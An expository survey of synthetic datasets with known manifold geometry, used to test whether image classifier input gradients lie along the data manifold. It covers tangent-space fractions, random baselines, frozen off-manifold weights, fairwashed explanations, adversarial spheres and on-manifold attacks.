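# Datasets with known manifold structure for testing where classifier gradients point

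## How to measure whether a gradient lies along the data

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input gradient of a score is the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. It has one entry per pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture, and it points in the direction where a small change to the image raises the score fastest. People use input gradients to explain individual predictions and to steer image generators towards a chosen class. In both uses, it matters whether the gradient points towards other realistic images or out of the set of realistic images.

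For photographs, nobody can determine exactly whether a gradient lies along the data, because nobody has a description of the set of realistic photographs. Some researchers therefore build datasets whose geometry they choose in advance, so they can compute which small changes to each image are realistic. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2023.

### The observation that needs explaining

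Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the gradients of two kinds of classifier. A standard model minimises its average loss (its penalty for wrong or unsure answers) on the training images as they are. A robust model, in their experiments, comes from adversarial training, which solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

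where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss, x for an image with label y, and δ for a perturbation that must stay within a small budget. At each step the procedure searches for the perturbation that hurts most, then updates the parameters on the perturbed image. For one of their models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budget allowed no pixel to move by more than 4/255 of its range.

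They then plotted the gradient of the loss for both kinds of model, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other features that people see in the picture. The standard models' gradients looked like noise. The same happened on handwritten digits and a subset of the large photo collection ImageNet. The authors called these experiments exploratory and asked for a closer investigation.

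Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, recount that later work found the effect in models smoothed with random noise as well as adversarially trained ones, and named it perceptually aligned gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its guiding classifier adversarially because such gradients should change an image in ways that look right to people.

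Whether a gradient "looks meaningful" is judged by eye, and Srinivas and colleagues partly blame this for the slow progress in explaining why robust models have such gradients. One proposed explanation, which can be quantified, is that robust gradients lie along the data manifold while standard gradients point off it.

### Manifold and tangent space

The ambient dimension d is the number of input coordinates. A 32 by 32 pixel grey image is a single point in a space with d = 1024. Almost every point in that space looks like random noise. Realistic images lie on a low-dimensional, possibly curved set called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which an image can move and stay on the manifold. For example, the surface of a ball is a manifold with k = 2 in a space with d = 3.

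A smooth manifold is almost flat near any of its points. The tangent space at a point x is the k-dimensional space of directions that, to first order, keep x on the manifold. For a handwritten digit, these directions might include slightly slanting or thickening the stroke. Any vector, including the gradient, splits in exactly one way into an on-manifold part, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold part, which is perpendicular to it.

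Many of the datasets in this field rely on an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of k numbers, the latent code. The decoder turns the code back into an image, and training reduces the difference between the input and output images. Because the decoder receives only k numbers, it can only produce a k-dimensional family of images. A variational autoencoder is also trained to keep the codes close to a normal distribution, so that a researcher can draw a code at random and decode it into a new image. A decoder is one example of a generator, meaning any function G that maps k numbers z to an image x = G(z).

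### Computing the fraction in tangent space

If the generator is differentiable, the tangent space can be computed with ordinary calculus. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used the measure below for classifiers in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, and Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the linear algebra in detail in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*.

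1. Compute the Jacobian J of the generator at z. This is a table with d rows and k columns, and column j records how each pixel changes when the j-th latent number changes a little. Automatic differentiation, the routine that trains neural networks, delivers it.
2. Check that the k columns are linearly independent. If they are, they span the tangent space at x = G(z). If the generator makes no use of one of its latent numbers, that column is zero and the true dimension is smaller than k.
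3. Orthonormalise the columns: replace them by k vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other, that span the same space. Call the resulting table U. A singular value decomposition of J yields U directly.
4. Compute the classifier's input gradient g at x.
5. Divide the length of Uᵀg by the length of g.

The fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the tangent space is ‖Uᵀg‖ / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the tangent space. It is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to it. Peng and colleagues describe the same number as the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto the tangent space.

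A surface in three dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Let G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²), a sheet bent into a trough, and take the point z = (1, 0), which lands at x = (1, 0, 1). The columns of J are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0). They are already at right angles, so it is enough to divide the first by its length, √5. Suppose the classifier's gradient there is g = (1, 1, 1). Its products with the two unit vectors are 3/√5 and 1, so

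‖Uᵀg‖² = 9/5 + 1 = 2.8, ‖g‖² = 3, fraction = √(2.8/3) ≈ 0.966.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but skipping it distorts the projection. Multiplying g by J Jᵀ instead of U Uᵀ gives (3, 1, 6), which is almost four times as long as g, though a perpendicular projection is never longer than the original vector. The result lies in the tangent space, but its length and direction are wrong because J Jᵀ gives the longer column too much weight. Peng and colleagues make the same point about image generators, where an attacker's optimisation in latent space applies exactly this distorted projection.

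Step 4 also involves choosing which gradient to measure. Bordt and colleagues use the gradient of the predicted class's score before the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities, whereas Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the class-score gradients, so if all of those lie in the tangent space, the loss gradient does too. But *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 result by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function h(x) to every class score adds the gradient of h to every score's gradient, but the softmax cancels h, so the probabilities stay the same. A fraction computed from one raw score can therefore change even when the classifier's behaviour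 doesn't. Adding h doesn't change the gradient of the loss or of the difference between two scores, so using either one avoids this problem.

### What a random direction would reach

A value of 0.966 is not high for that surface. Even a direction unrelated to the data has some component in the tangent space, and the size of that component depends on k and d.

The random baseline is derived from a vector of length 1 in a uniformly random direction. We can rotate the axes so that the first k span the tangent space, and the vector's direction is still uniformly random. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. The squared fraction is the sum of the first k squares, so its average is exactly k/d. The square root of this average, √(k/d), is the random baseline.

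(Strictly, this is the root of the average square. The plain average of the fraction is a little lower, 0.785 rather than 0.816 on the bent sheet, but at k = 10 the gap is already below three per cent.)

For the bent sheet, the baseline is √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. In three dimensions we can also compute the exact odds, because the component of a random unit vector along a fixed axis is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The gradient (1, 1, 1), scaled to length 1, has a component of about 0.258 perpendicular to the surface. About 26% of random directions have a perpendicular component that small or smaller, and therefore score 0.966 or higher. The gradient's score of 0.966 is thus almost no evidence that it is related to the surface.

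The baseline is much lower for images. The autoencoder-generated digits of Bordt and colleagues have k = 10 and d = 1024, so the baseline is about 0.1 and a fraction of 0.3 is far above chance.

It helps to square the number. Because the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of g are at right angles, Pythagoras gives

‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²,

so the squared fraction is the share of the gradient's squared length that is on-manifold. Bordt and colleagues report a mean fraction of 0.31 for a standard model on those digits. A gradient with that fraction has just under 10% of its squared length in the tangent space and over 90% outside it. It also has about ten times the share that a random direction would have. Both descriptions are correct, and an author who gives only one of them can make the same gradient look well aligned or badly aligned. The share, like the fraction, should always come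 with its baseline, and comparisons between datasets with different k/d mean little without it.

### Gradients along the manifold and insensitivity to noise off it

So far, the fraction is a purely geometric measure. Srinivas and colleagues connected it to robustness with a theorem whose proof is short enough to give in full.

Add random noise u to an image x, with every coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let u_off be the off-manifold part of the noise. For a model output f, compare how much it reacts to the off-manifold part with how much it reacts to the whole:

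ρ₁ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

A small ρ₁ means that the model is relatively robust off the manifold. Let ρ₂ be the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length, ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖², which is 1 minus the square of the on-manifold fraction. The theorem is that ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal in the limit as σ goes to 0.

This follows from a first-order Taylor expansion. For a tiny perturbation u, f(x + u) − f(x) equals g·u, up to terms that vanish faster. The coordinates of u are independent with variance σ², so the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖². In the numerator, g·u_off equals g_off·u, because projecting the noise gives the same product as projecting the gradient, so its average square is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by σ²‖g‖² cancels σ² and gives ρ₂.

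On the bent sheet, let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, whose gradient is (1, 1, 1) everywhere, and set σ = 0.1. The mean squared change in f is 0.03 under the full noise and 0.002 under its off-manifold part. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.067, which equals 1 − 0.933, as expected. Because f is linear, the match holds here for noise of any size, provided "off-manifold" means perpendicular to the tangent plane at x.

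The tangent plane approximates the surface well only close to x. A step of t times (1, 0, 2) from the point (1, 0, 1) stays in the plane but ends t² below the surface, a gap of 0.01 for t = 0.1 and 1 for t = 1. With larger noise the theorem is approximate, and its accuracy depends on how curved the manifold is. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for it to remain useful.

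ρ is exactly zero when a function's output depends only on the point of the manifold nearest to x. A small move perpendicular to the manifold doesn't change that nearest point, so the output stays the same and the whole gradient is tangent. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) builds a statistical method on functions with this structure.

None of this explains why a robust model should have a small ρ. The theorem restates "the gradient lies along the manifold" as "the model is insensitive to noise off it", but doesn't explain what makes the model insensitive. A partial answer starts with the fact that ordinary training doesn't constrain the off-manifold gradient. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that for a classifier on a low-dimensional manifold, there are others that agree with it everywhere on the manifold, and so share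 its on-manifold gradient, but have almost any off-manifold gradient. Training data sit on the manifold, so the loss constrains only the on-manifold part of the gradient, and the rest depends on chance details of initialisation and optimisation. On this view, the noise in a standard gradient is largely this unconstrained part.

Robust training should shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient more than the on-manifold part. Srinivas and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which the training objective adds a penalty λ‖g‖² on the squared length of the gradient (λ sets its weight). By Pythagoras, the penalty splits into λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². The model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking the on-manifold part too far hurts its performance. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not worsen the fit to the training data. The penalty treats all directions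 alike, so it should reduce the off-manifold part first. This argument is plausible, but Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof of it, and their support for the claim that robust models are robust off the manifold is experimental.

Later writers sometimes state the result more firmly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) says that a classifier trained to be more robust off the manifold than on it has gradients that are forced to lie approximately in the tangent space. Whether that follows depends on how the noise is scaled. The theorem uses ordinary noise, which has nearly all of its squared length off the manifold (99% when k = 10 and d = 1024). If an experimenter instead applies on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length, the average squared reactions are proportional to ‖g_on‖²/k and ‖g_off‖²/(d − k). These are equal exactly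 when the fraction is √(k/d), the random baseline, so with equal lengths, "more robust off than on" guarantees only that the gradient is better than random. A gradient with a fraction of 0.31 on the digits meets this condition, with an on-manifold reaction about eleven times the off-manifold one, but over 90% of its squared length is still off the manifold. Only a small ρ₁, as the theorem defines it, puts the gradient close to the tangent space.

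### Why the geometry has to be known

The computation requires U, which is unknown for natural images. Some empirical evidence supports the hypothesis that these images concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold, but the manifold's exact shape, including its dimension k, is unknown. Each photograph is a single point, without the neighbouring photographs that would show which directions lie along the manifold.

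Researchers can estimate the tangent space by fitting a model to the data, but this introduces two kinds of error. First, if the estimated space is tilted from the true one by an angle of up to α, the measured fraction can be wrong by as much as sin α, and readers cannot tell from the fraction alone whether the gradient is badly aligned or the manifold is badly estimated. Second, the fraction depends on the choice of k, because adding directions to the tangent space can only raise it, and at k = d it is 1 for every vector. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best image generators among variational autoencoders need latent codes almost as large as the image, and at that size the test cannot separate well-aligned gradients from badly aligned ones.

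A tangent space is exact when it is computed from the process that generated the data, and there are two ways to get one. The first is to write the process as a formula or as a program that draws pictures from a few parameters. The designer then chooses k and knows what each direction means, but the data look little like photographs. This approach is also used outside work on classifiers. *Align Your Tangent* (2025) studies image generators that need very few steps. It checks the vectors that drive their training on a synthetic two-dimensional manifold whose tangent directions are vertical and horizontal movement, splitting each vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to the manifold.

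The second approach is to train a generative network on real images, freeze it, and use its outputs as the dataset. The classifier trains on these outputs, which lie on the network's manifold by construction, so the measurement is valid even if the network imitates the real images poorly. A poor imitation does limit what can be inferred about the real images.

A third kind of dataset has a planted feature instead of a known tangent space. The designer puts the information about the label (the signal) at a known place in the image and checks whether the gradient is large there. This test can detect a gradient that highlights a distractor, which is an object that varies realistically but has no bearing on the label. The fraction of the gradient in tangent space cannot reveal this error, because such a gradient can lie entirely along the data manifold.

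## Data confined to a flat subspace

The simplest manifold is a flat subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin of the input space. Every point on it has the same tangent space, so one orthonormal basis works for the whole dataset. With flat data, a short calculation also shows why an ordinary classifier keeps a large off-manifold gradient, and how large it is.

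### Why training leaves the off-manifold weights unchanged

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) starts with linear regression, where the model is f(x) = w·x and training minimises the squared error. For one training input x with target value y, the derivative of ½(w·x − y)² with respect to w is (w·x − y)x, a multiple of the input. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this derivative at each step, so the total change in w is a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so their weighted sum does too, and training doesn't change the part of w perpendicular to the subspace. The model's input gradient is w, so the off-manifold part of that gradient keeps its random initial value after training.

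The same reasoning works for a neural network with one layer of m hidden units:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

Here wᵢ is the list of d weights connecting the input to unit i, and uᵢ is the weight of that unit in the output. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. A unit is active at x if wᵢ·x is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Let L′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For one training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is L′uᵢx if the unit is active and zero if it isn't. This is again a number times x, so the off-manifold part of each wᵢ never changes.

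He et al. prove this for the first layer of ReLU networks of any depth when all layers are trained. They also illustrate it on MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, using a network with 98.14% test accuracy. They found the direction in which the digits vary least and changed the first-layer weights along it. This changed the network's output for a digit only when they also moved the digit in that direction.

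The argument depends on the optimiser and the architecture. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam rescales each coordinate of the update separately, which generally pushes the update out of the subspace. In a convolutional network, the first layer's small filters slide over the image, so their updates are weighted sums of image patches instead of whole images. Patches from even a 28-dimensional family of images can span all nine dimensions of a 3 by 3 filter, in which case no filter weight is frozen.

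### How large the leftover gradient is

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate the size of the leftover gradient for the network N above. They draw each first-layer weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, set each uᵢ to plus or minus 1/√m at random, and train only the first layer to separate two classes. Let d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and k = 28.

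The input gradient at x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units. On the data, the network's output depends only on the on-manifold parts of the weights. Neither the course of training nor the set of active units depends on the off-manifold parts, so these are still independent normal draws when training ends. Each off-manifold coordinate of the gradient then has variance 1/(md) times the number of active units. If half the units are active, the variance is 1/(2d). There are d − k such coordinates, so

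average of ‖g_off‖² = (d − k)/(2d) = 756/1568 ≈ 0.482,

and the length of g_off is about 0.69. With 756 independent coordinates, this length typically varies by less than 3% from one initialisation to the next. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues give guaranteed bounds: for these numbers, the length is at least 0.49 and at most 0.98, and each bound fails with probability below 10⁻²⁰.

This calculation gives the length of the off-manifold part but not the fraction of the gradient in tangent space, which also depends on how much the on-manifold part grows. Before training, all coordinates of the gradient have the same variance, so the fraction is the random baseline, √(28/784) ≈ 0.19, and the on-manifold part is about 0.13 long. If training makes that part five times longer, the fraction rises to 0.69. So a standard network can score far above the baseline while it still has all of the off-manifold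 gradient it started with.

Whether the leftover gradient does harm depends on its size relative to the network's score. Suppose an image has pixel values around 1, and therefore a length of about 28, and the network gives it a score of 3. If the gradient stayed constant, an off-manifold step of length 3/0.69 ≈ 4.3 would bring the score to zero, and a slightly longer one would flip the predicted class. A perturbed input like this, close to the original but classified differently, is called an adversarial example.

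The gradient changes along the way, so a large gradient alone doesn't prove that a small step can flip the class. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a small step is enough, and that the same direction works for every image, up to sign. The direction is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over all hidden units, active or not, using only the off-manifold part of each wᵢ. Moving against this direction reduces the input to the units that raise the score and increases the input to those that lower it.

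Their proof requires d − k to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which they describe as a technical limitation. This limitation is severe, since with d = 784 and k = 28 the theorem covers networks of at most three hidden units. The gradient calculation has no such restriction and makes a shared direction plausible for wide networks too. If half the units are active, the sum over all units makes an angle of about 45 degrees with each image's own off-manifold gradient.

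Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Their argument doesn't carry over directly, because only directions perpendicular to every training input are frozen, and a curved manifold has fewer of these than off-manifold directions. A circle in the plane has k = 1, but its points span both dimensions, so nothing is frozen. Later work on gradient descent includes *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025), which covers convolutional networks, and *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), which cites the flat-subspace result and studies convergence speed from the perspective of adversarial robustness.

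### Smaller initial weights, weight decay and noise

The leftover gradient comes from the initial weights, so it shrinks in proportion to them. Melamed and colleagues prove that with an initial variance of 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the off-manifold gradient has length at most 1/√d with high probability. For d = 784, this bound is 0.036. The calculation above gives a typical length of 0.018, about 40 times smaller than with a variance of 1/d.

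Weight decay, a penalty of ½λ times the squared length of the weights, also works. With step size η, each training step multiplies the off-manifold weights by 1 − ηλ, and the training examples contribute no gradient to offset this. A 40-fold reduction takes about 3.7/(ηλ) steps, or 37,000 steps if η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, which their theorems don't cover. One dataset was random points on a sphere inside a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space. The other was MNIST projected onto its first 32 principal components, the mutually perpendicular directions along which the digits vary most. For 200 points from each dataset, they measured how far an attack had to move the point to change its predicted label. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor increased this distance for attacks perpendicular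 to the subspace and for unrestricted attacks. The distance barely changed for attacks within the subspace, as expected if the initial weights matter only off the manifold.

Both remedies have drawbacks. He and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the output more stable off the subspace but raised both training and test loss. They also proved that when the weights of a deep network without ReLUs start close to zero, training takes a long time to move them away from it. For a ten-layer network, their lower bound on this time grows about 19-fold when the overall starting weights are 40 times smaller.

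Depth also complicates the frozen-weights argument, because the later layers train and can amplify whatever passes through the first layer. For a deep ReLU network, He and colleagues prove an upper bound on the off-manifold change that contains the product of the squared norms of the later weight matrices. In deep networks without ReLUs, the off-manifold gradient can shrink or grow during training, depending on the initial weights.

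A third remedy is to add noise to the training inputs in the off-manifold directions, so that the weights in those directions receive updates. He and colleagues show that, for a linear model, training on N examples with noise of standard deviation σ shrinks the off-manifold weights to about 1/(σ√N). The squared off-manifold change in the output then falls as 1/N. In their experiments with ReLU networks, it fell much more slowly, as 1/N^a with a between 0.33 and 0.46. If a is 0.4, a tenfold reduction takes about 300 times as much data. The noise also can't be very small, because a linear model's training time in these directions grows as 1/σ².

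Real images resemble this noisy case more than the exactly flat one. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 principal components capture 90% of the variance of MNIST and 153 capture 95%. The variance in the remaining directions is small but not zero, so training changes the weights in those directions slowly instead of leaving them fixed.

The noise result also suggests why adversarial training should reduce the off-manifold gradient on flat data. The perturbed inputs leave the subspace but keep their original labels, so training on them updates the first-layer weights in directions that the clean data never reach, and the loss penalises any response to those directions.

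### Setting the off-manifold gradient on purpose

Ordinary training leaves the off-manifold gradient at a random value, but a model's owner can also set it deliberately. Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a linear model whose inputs are gender (coded as 1 or −1), income and tax paid. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so all the data lies in the plane perpendicular to n = (0, 0.4, −1).

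The bank's original weights are w = (0.9, 0.1, 0), which discriminate heavily by gender. The bank then adds 1000n to get (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Since n·x = 0 for every applicant, no score changes. But tax and income dominate the new model's gradient, so someone who inspects it would conclude that gender hardly matters.

The fraction of the gradient in tangent space is 0.999 for the original model and 0.0008 for the altered one, although the two models agree on every applicant. Both gradients have the same projection onto the plane, (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and the discrimination is visible in that projection. Anders and colleagues therefore propose projecting gradients onto the tangent space before using them as explanations.

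The general theorem of Anders and colleagues, which also covers curved manifolds, bounds how far the altered gradient must be from the one the model's owner wants to show. If the entries of the original and desired gradients lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference per pixel between the altered and desired gradients is at most k/d, which is 0.036 for k = 28 and d = 784. A gradient with only a small fraction in the tangent space is therefore no evidence that the model classifies the data badly.

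### Digits projected onto a flat subspace

Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, measured alignment on a version of MNIST confined to a flat subspace. They stacked principal components as the rows of a matrix W and replaced each digit x (a row of pixel values) with xWᵀW, its projection onto the subspace the components span. The projected images still look like digits, and an ordinary network reached 92% accuracy on them.

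The dimension of the subspace is unclear. The paper gives k = 28 but also describes fitting "k components for each class", which for ten digits could mean up to 280 dimensions. This affects the random baseline, which is 0.19 for 28 dimensions and 0.60 for 280. *Persistent Classification* (2024) and *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeat the ambiguous description. The total is probably 28, because Geyer and colleagues also call k the rank of the projection and generate valid data points from lists of k numbers. The modest accuracy also suggests 28, since 280 dimensions should preserve nearly all the variance of the digits.

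The experiment used two-layer networks with 1,568 units in each hidden layer, trained in four ways: ordinarily, with adversarial training, with a penalty for poor alignment, and with both. The penalty was a multiple of ‖g‖/‖g_on‖, the reciprocal of the fraction of the gradient's norm that lies in the tangent space. Adversarial training raised alignment well above the ordinary network's, to slightly below the level reached with the penalty. This agrees with the expectation from the frozen weights.

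They then used two attacks to test whether alignment in turn makes a network robust. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The network with the alignment penalty did somewhat better than the ordinary one against the single-step attack, but it gained too little against the iterated attack for them to call it robust. Adversarial training helped far more against both attacks. Adding the penalty to adversarial training helped further, but only against the single-step attack.

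Geyer and colleagues suggest that alignment with a flat manifold protects only against linear attacks. A related explanation is that the penalty acts on the gradient at the training images, and a single-step attack uses only that gradient. An iterated attack leaves the subspace after its first step and then follows gradients at points where the penalty didn't apply. Either way, the experiment is evidence that robustness leads to alignment, but that alignment at the data points isn't enough for robustness. Geyer and colleagues presented the experiment as a workshop poster and call it preliminary, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight.

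### Decision boundaries in two and three dimensions

In two or three dimensions, one can draw a network's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, placed points of two classes on a line in a square and on a flat sheet in a cube, and trained a network with 4,000 hidden units on each. In the cube, the boundary moved close to the whole sheet within a few epochs (passes through the data), rather than standing upright between the clusters of the two classes. It then formed shallow dimples, so that it ran just below the points of one class and just above those of the other. The gradients at the data points were nearly perpendicular to the sheet.

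Shamir and colleagues argue that a large perpendicular gradient makes training easier because the boundary has to bend only slightly to put every point on the correct side. They also argue that adversarial training deepens these bends, or dimples, so the shortest way across the boundary runs partly along the data manifold. This would give robust models a larger on-manifold gradient.

The frozen weights can't fully explain these pictures. The sheet misses the origin, and every training input has a vertical component of 0.5, so training does update the weights in the vertical direction, the only off-manifold one. The perpendicular gradient may therefore be partly learned. It was probably also large before training, because Shamir and colleagues gave the output weights a size of order 1, tens of times larger than 1/√m for this width.

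Melamed and colleagues later ran similar toy experiments on subspaces, with 7 points on a line and 25 points on a plane. Ordinary training again produced a boundary close to the data. Weight decay or smaller initial weights moved the boundary much further away in the perpendicular direction, and in some runs it was almost perpendicular to the subspace, like the expected wall. Training on flat data therefore does not always produce the dimpled shape. Geyer and colleagues report weak support for the dimpled shape on their projected digits, where straight lines between images crossed the decision boundary at an oblique angle.

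### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Reducing the off-manifold gradient doesn't protect a model against perturbations along the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, using synthetic data with normally distributed classes and a known manifold. They solved the min-max problem of adversarial training exactly for attacks confined to the manifold and compared the result with ordinary adversarial training. They proved that on-manifold attacks can do substantial damage, and that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and largely ignores on-manifold ones.

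They found the same division on MNIST, where they approximated on-manifold attacks by changing the latent code of a generative network. The table gives the accuracy of four models under two iterated attacks.

| Training | Attack on pixels | Attack on latent code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| Adversarial, on latent code | 2.11% | 96.78% |
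| Adversarial, on both | 95.70% | 96.03% |

Each kind of adversarial training protected against the attack it trained on but hardly at all against the other. The comparison isn't quite even, because a small change in the latent code can produce a large change in the image.

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they limited the length of the perturbations and approximated the manifold of each class by a flat subspace. On CIFAR-10, they confined the attack to either the 500 directions in which the images of a class vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. A standard model's accuracy fell to 12% under attack in the high-variance directions and 22% in the low-variance ones. They conclude that an adversarially trained model is also more vulnerable in the high-variance directions. But the accuracies they quote for 1,000 directions, 58.74% for low variance and 66.43% for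 high variance, imply the opposite, so they may have swapped the two labels.

The flat example with d = 784 and k = 28 shows how the result for the standard model can hold even if standard models are most vulnerable off the manifold, though the two seem to conflict. After training has made the on-manifold gradient five times longer, its length is 0.67, spread over 28 directions. The off-manifold gradient has about the same length, 0.69, but is spread over 756 directions, so an attacker confined to 28 of them would typically find a gradient of only 0.13. Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of directions, which favours the on-manifold attack even when the off-manifold gradient is longer in total.

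## Spheres and curves given by a formula

The tangent space of a sphere or a curve, unlike that of a flat subspace, changes direction from point to point, but a formula still gives it exactly. Each class can also have its own manifold, and a classifier can then classify every point correctly while its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), trained networks to tell apart two spheres centred on the origin of a 500-dimensional space, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3. They drew each data point by taking 500 independent normal random numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3, with equal probability.

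As a point x moves along a sphere, x·x stays constant. Differentiating gives 2x·v = 0 for its velocity v, so the tangent space at x contains every direction perpendicular to x. In 500-dimensional space, the tangent space has k = 499 dimensions, and the only off-manifold direction is along x. The random baseline is √(499/500) ≈ 0.999.

The simplest perfect classifier compares the length of x with 1.15, the radius halfway between the spheres. Its score is f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1.15, and its gradient, x/‖x‖, is radial. The fraction of the gradient in tangent space is therefore 0, compared with 0.999 for a random direction.

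This also holds for shapes other than spheres. Suppose a score is −1 everywhere on one class manifold and 1 everywhere on the other. Moving along either manifold doesn't change the score, so any nonzero gradient at a point on the manifold is entirely off-manifold.

A classifier can make no errors without being exactly radial, though. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic network", whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the axes, and up to a constant factor, its score is

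f(z) = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies every point of both spheres correctly if and only if each α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.592 and 1. When they trained this network on 50 million points, all 500 values ended up in that range. The gradient is proportional to (α₁z₁, …, α₅₀₀z₅₀₀), which is exactly radial only where all the α that matter are equal. By a standard inequality (Kantorovich's), the fraction in tangent space can't exceed (1 − 0.592)/(1 + 0.592) ≈ 0.26 for any error-free network of this form. That is still far below the random baseline.

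### The gradients of trained networks on the spheres

Some of Gilmer and colleagues' results constrain the direction of gradients, although they did not measure it. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points. They then searched for errors on the spheres by repeatedly moving a point along the gradient of the loss and rescaling it to its original length after each step. The rescaling cancels the radial part of the step, so the attack can make progress only through the tangent part of the gradient.

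The attack succeeded. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The mean distance is also only slightly more than the 0.15 between the inner sphere and the ideal boundary. The trained network is therefore very different from the ideal classifier, whose score is constant along the sphere.

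The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains most of why errors can be so close to typical points even when the error rate is so low. Nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator, so even if a network's errors are all packed into one cap around a pole, the cap's edge is close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for a fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 500, their approximation gives a distance of at most about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and at most about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. When they trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

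The quadratic network allows a rough estimate of the fraction of the gradient that lies in tangent space. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on one million points instead of 50 million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 α values fell outside the permitted range. (The paper gives both 325 and 394, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.) The errors from these values cancel out at typical points because the score sums terms from all 500. At a typical point, the squared fraction is roughly the variance of the α values divided by the average of their squares. If the average α is midway between the limits of the permitted range, the fraction is about 0.33 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and about 0.48 for 10⁻¹¹.

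On this dataset, a larger fraction of the gradient in tangent space is a sign of a worse classifier. Ordinary training can create this problem. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with all its α values in the permitted range and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again, so some values had left the range.

### Where the other class lies

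Bordt and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier should have gradients tangent to the manifold, which seems to contradict the results on spheres. They treat the difference between two class scores as an estimate of the logarithm of the ratio of the image's probability densities under the two classes. They model each class's density at an image as the density at the nearest point of the manifold, multiplied by a factor that falls with distance from the manifold. If both classes share one manifold, this factor is the same for both and cancels in the ratio. The ratio then depends only on the nearest point of the manifold, so its gradient is tangent.

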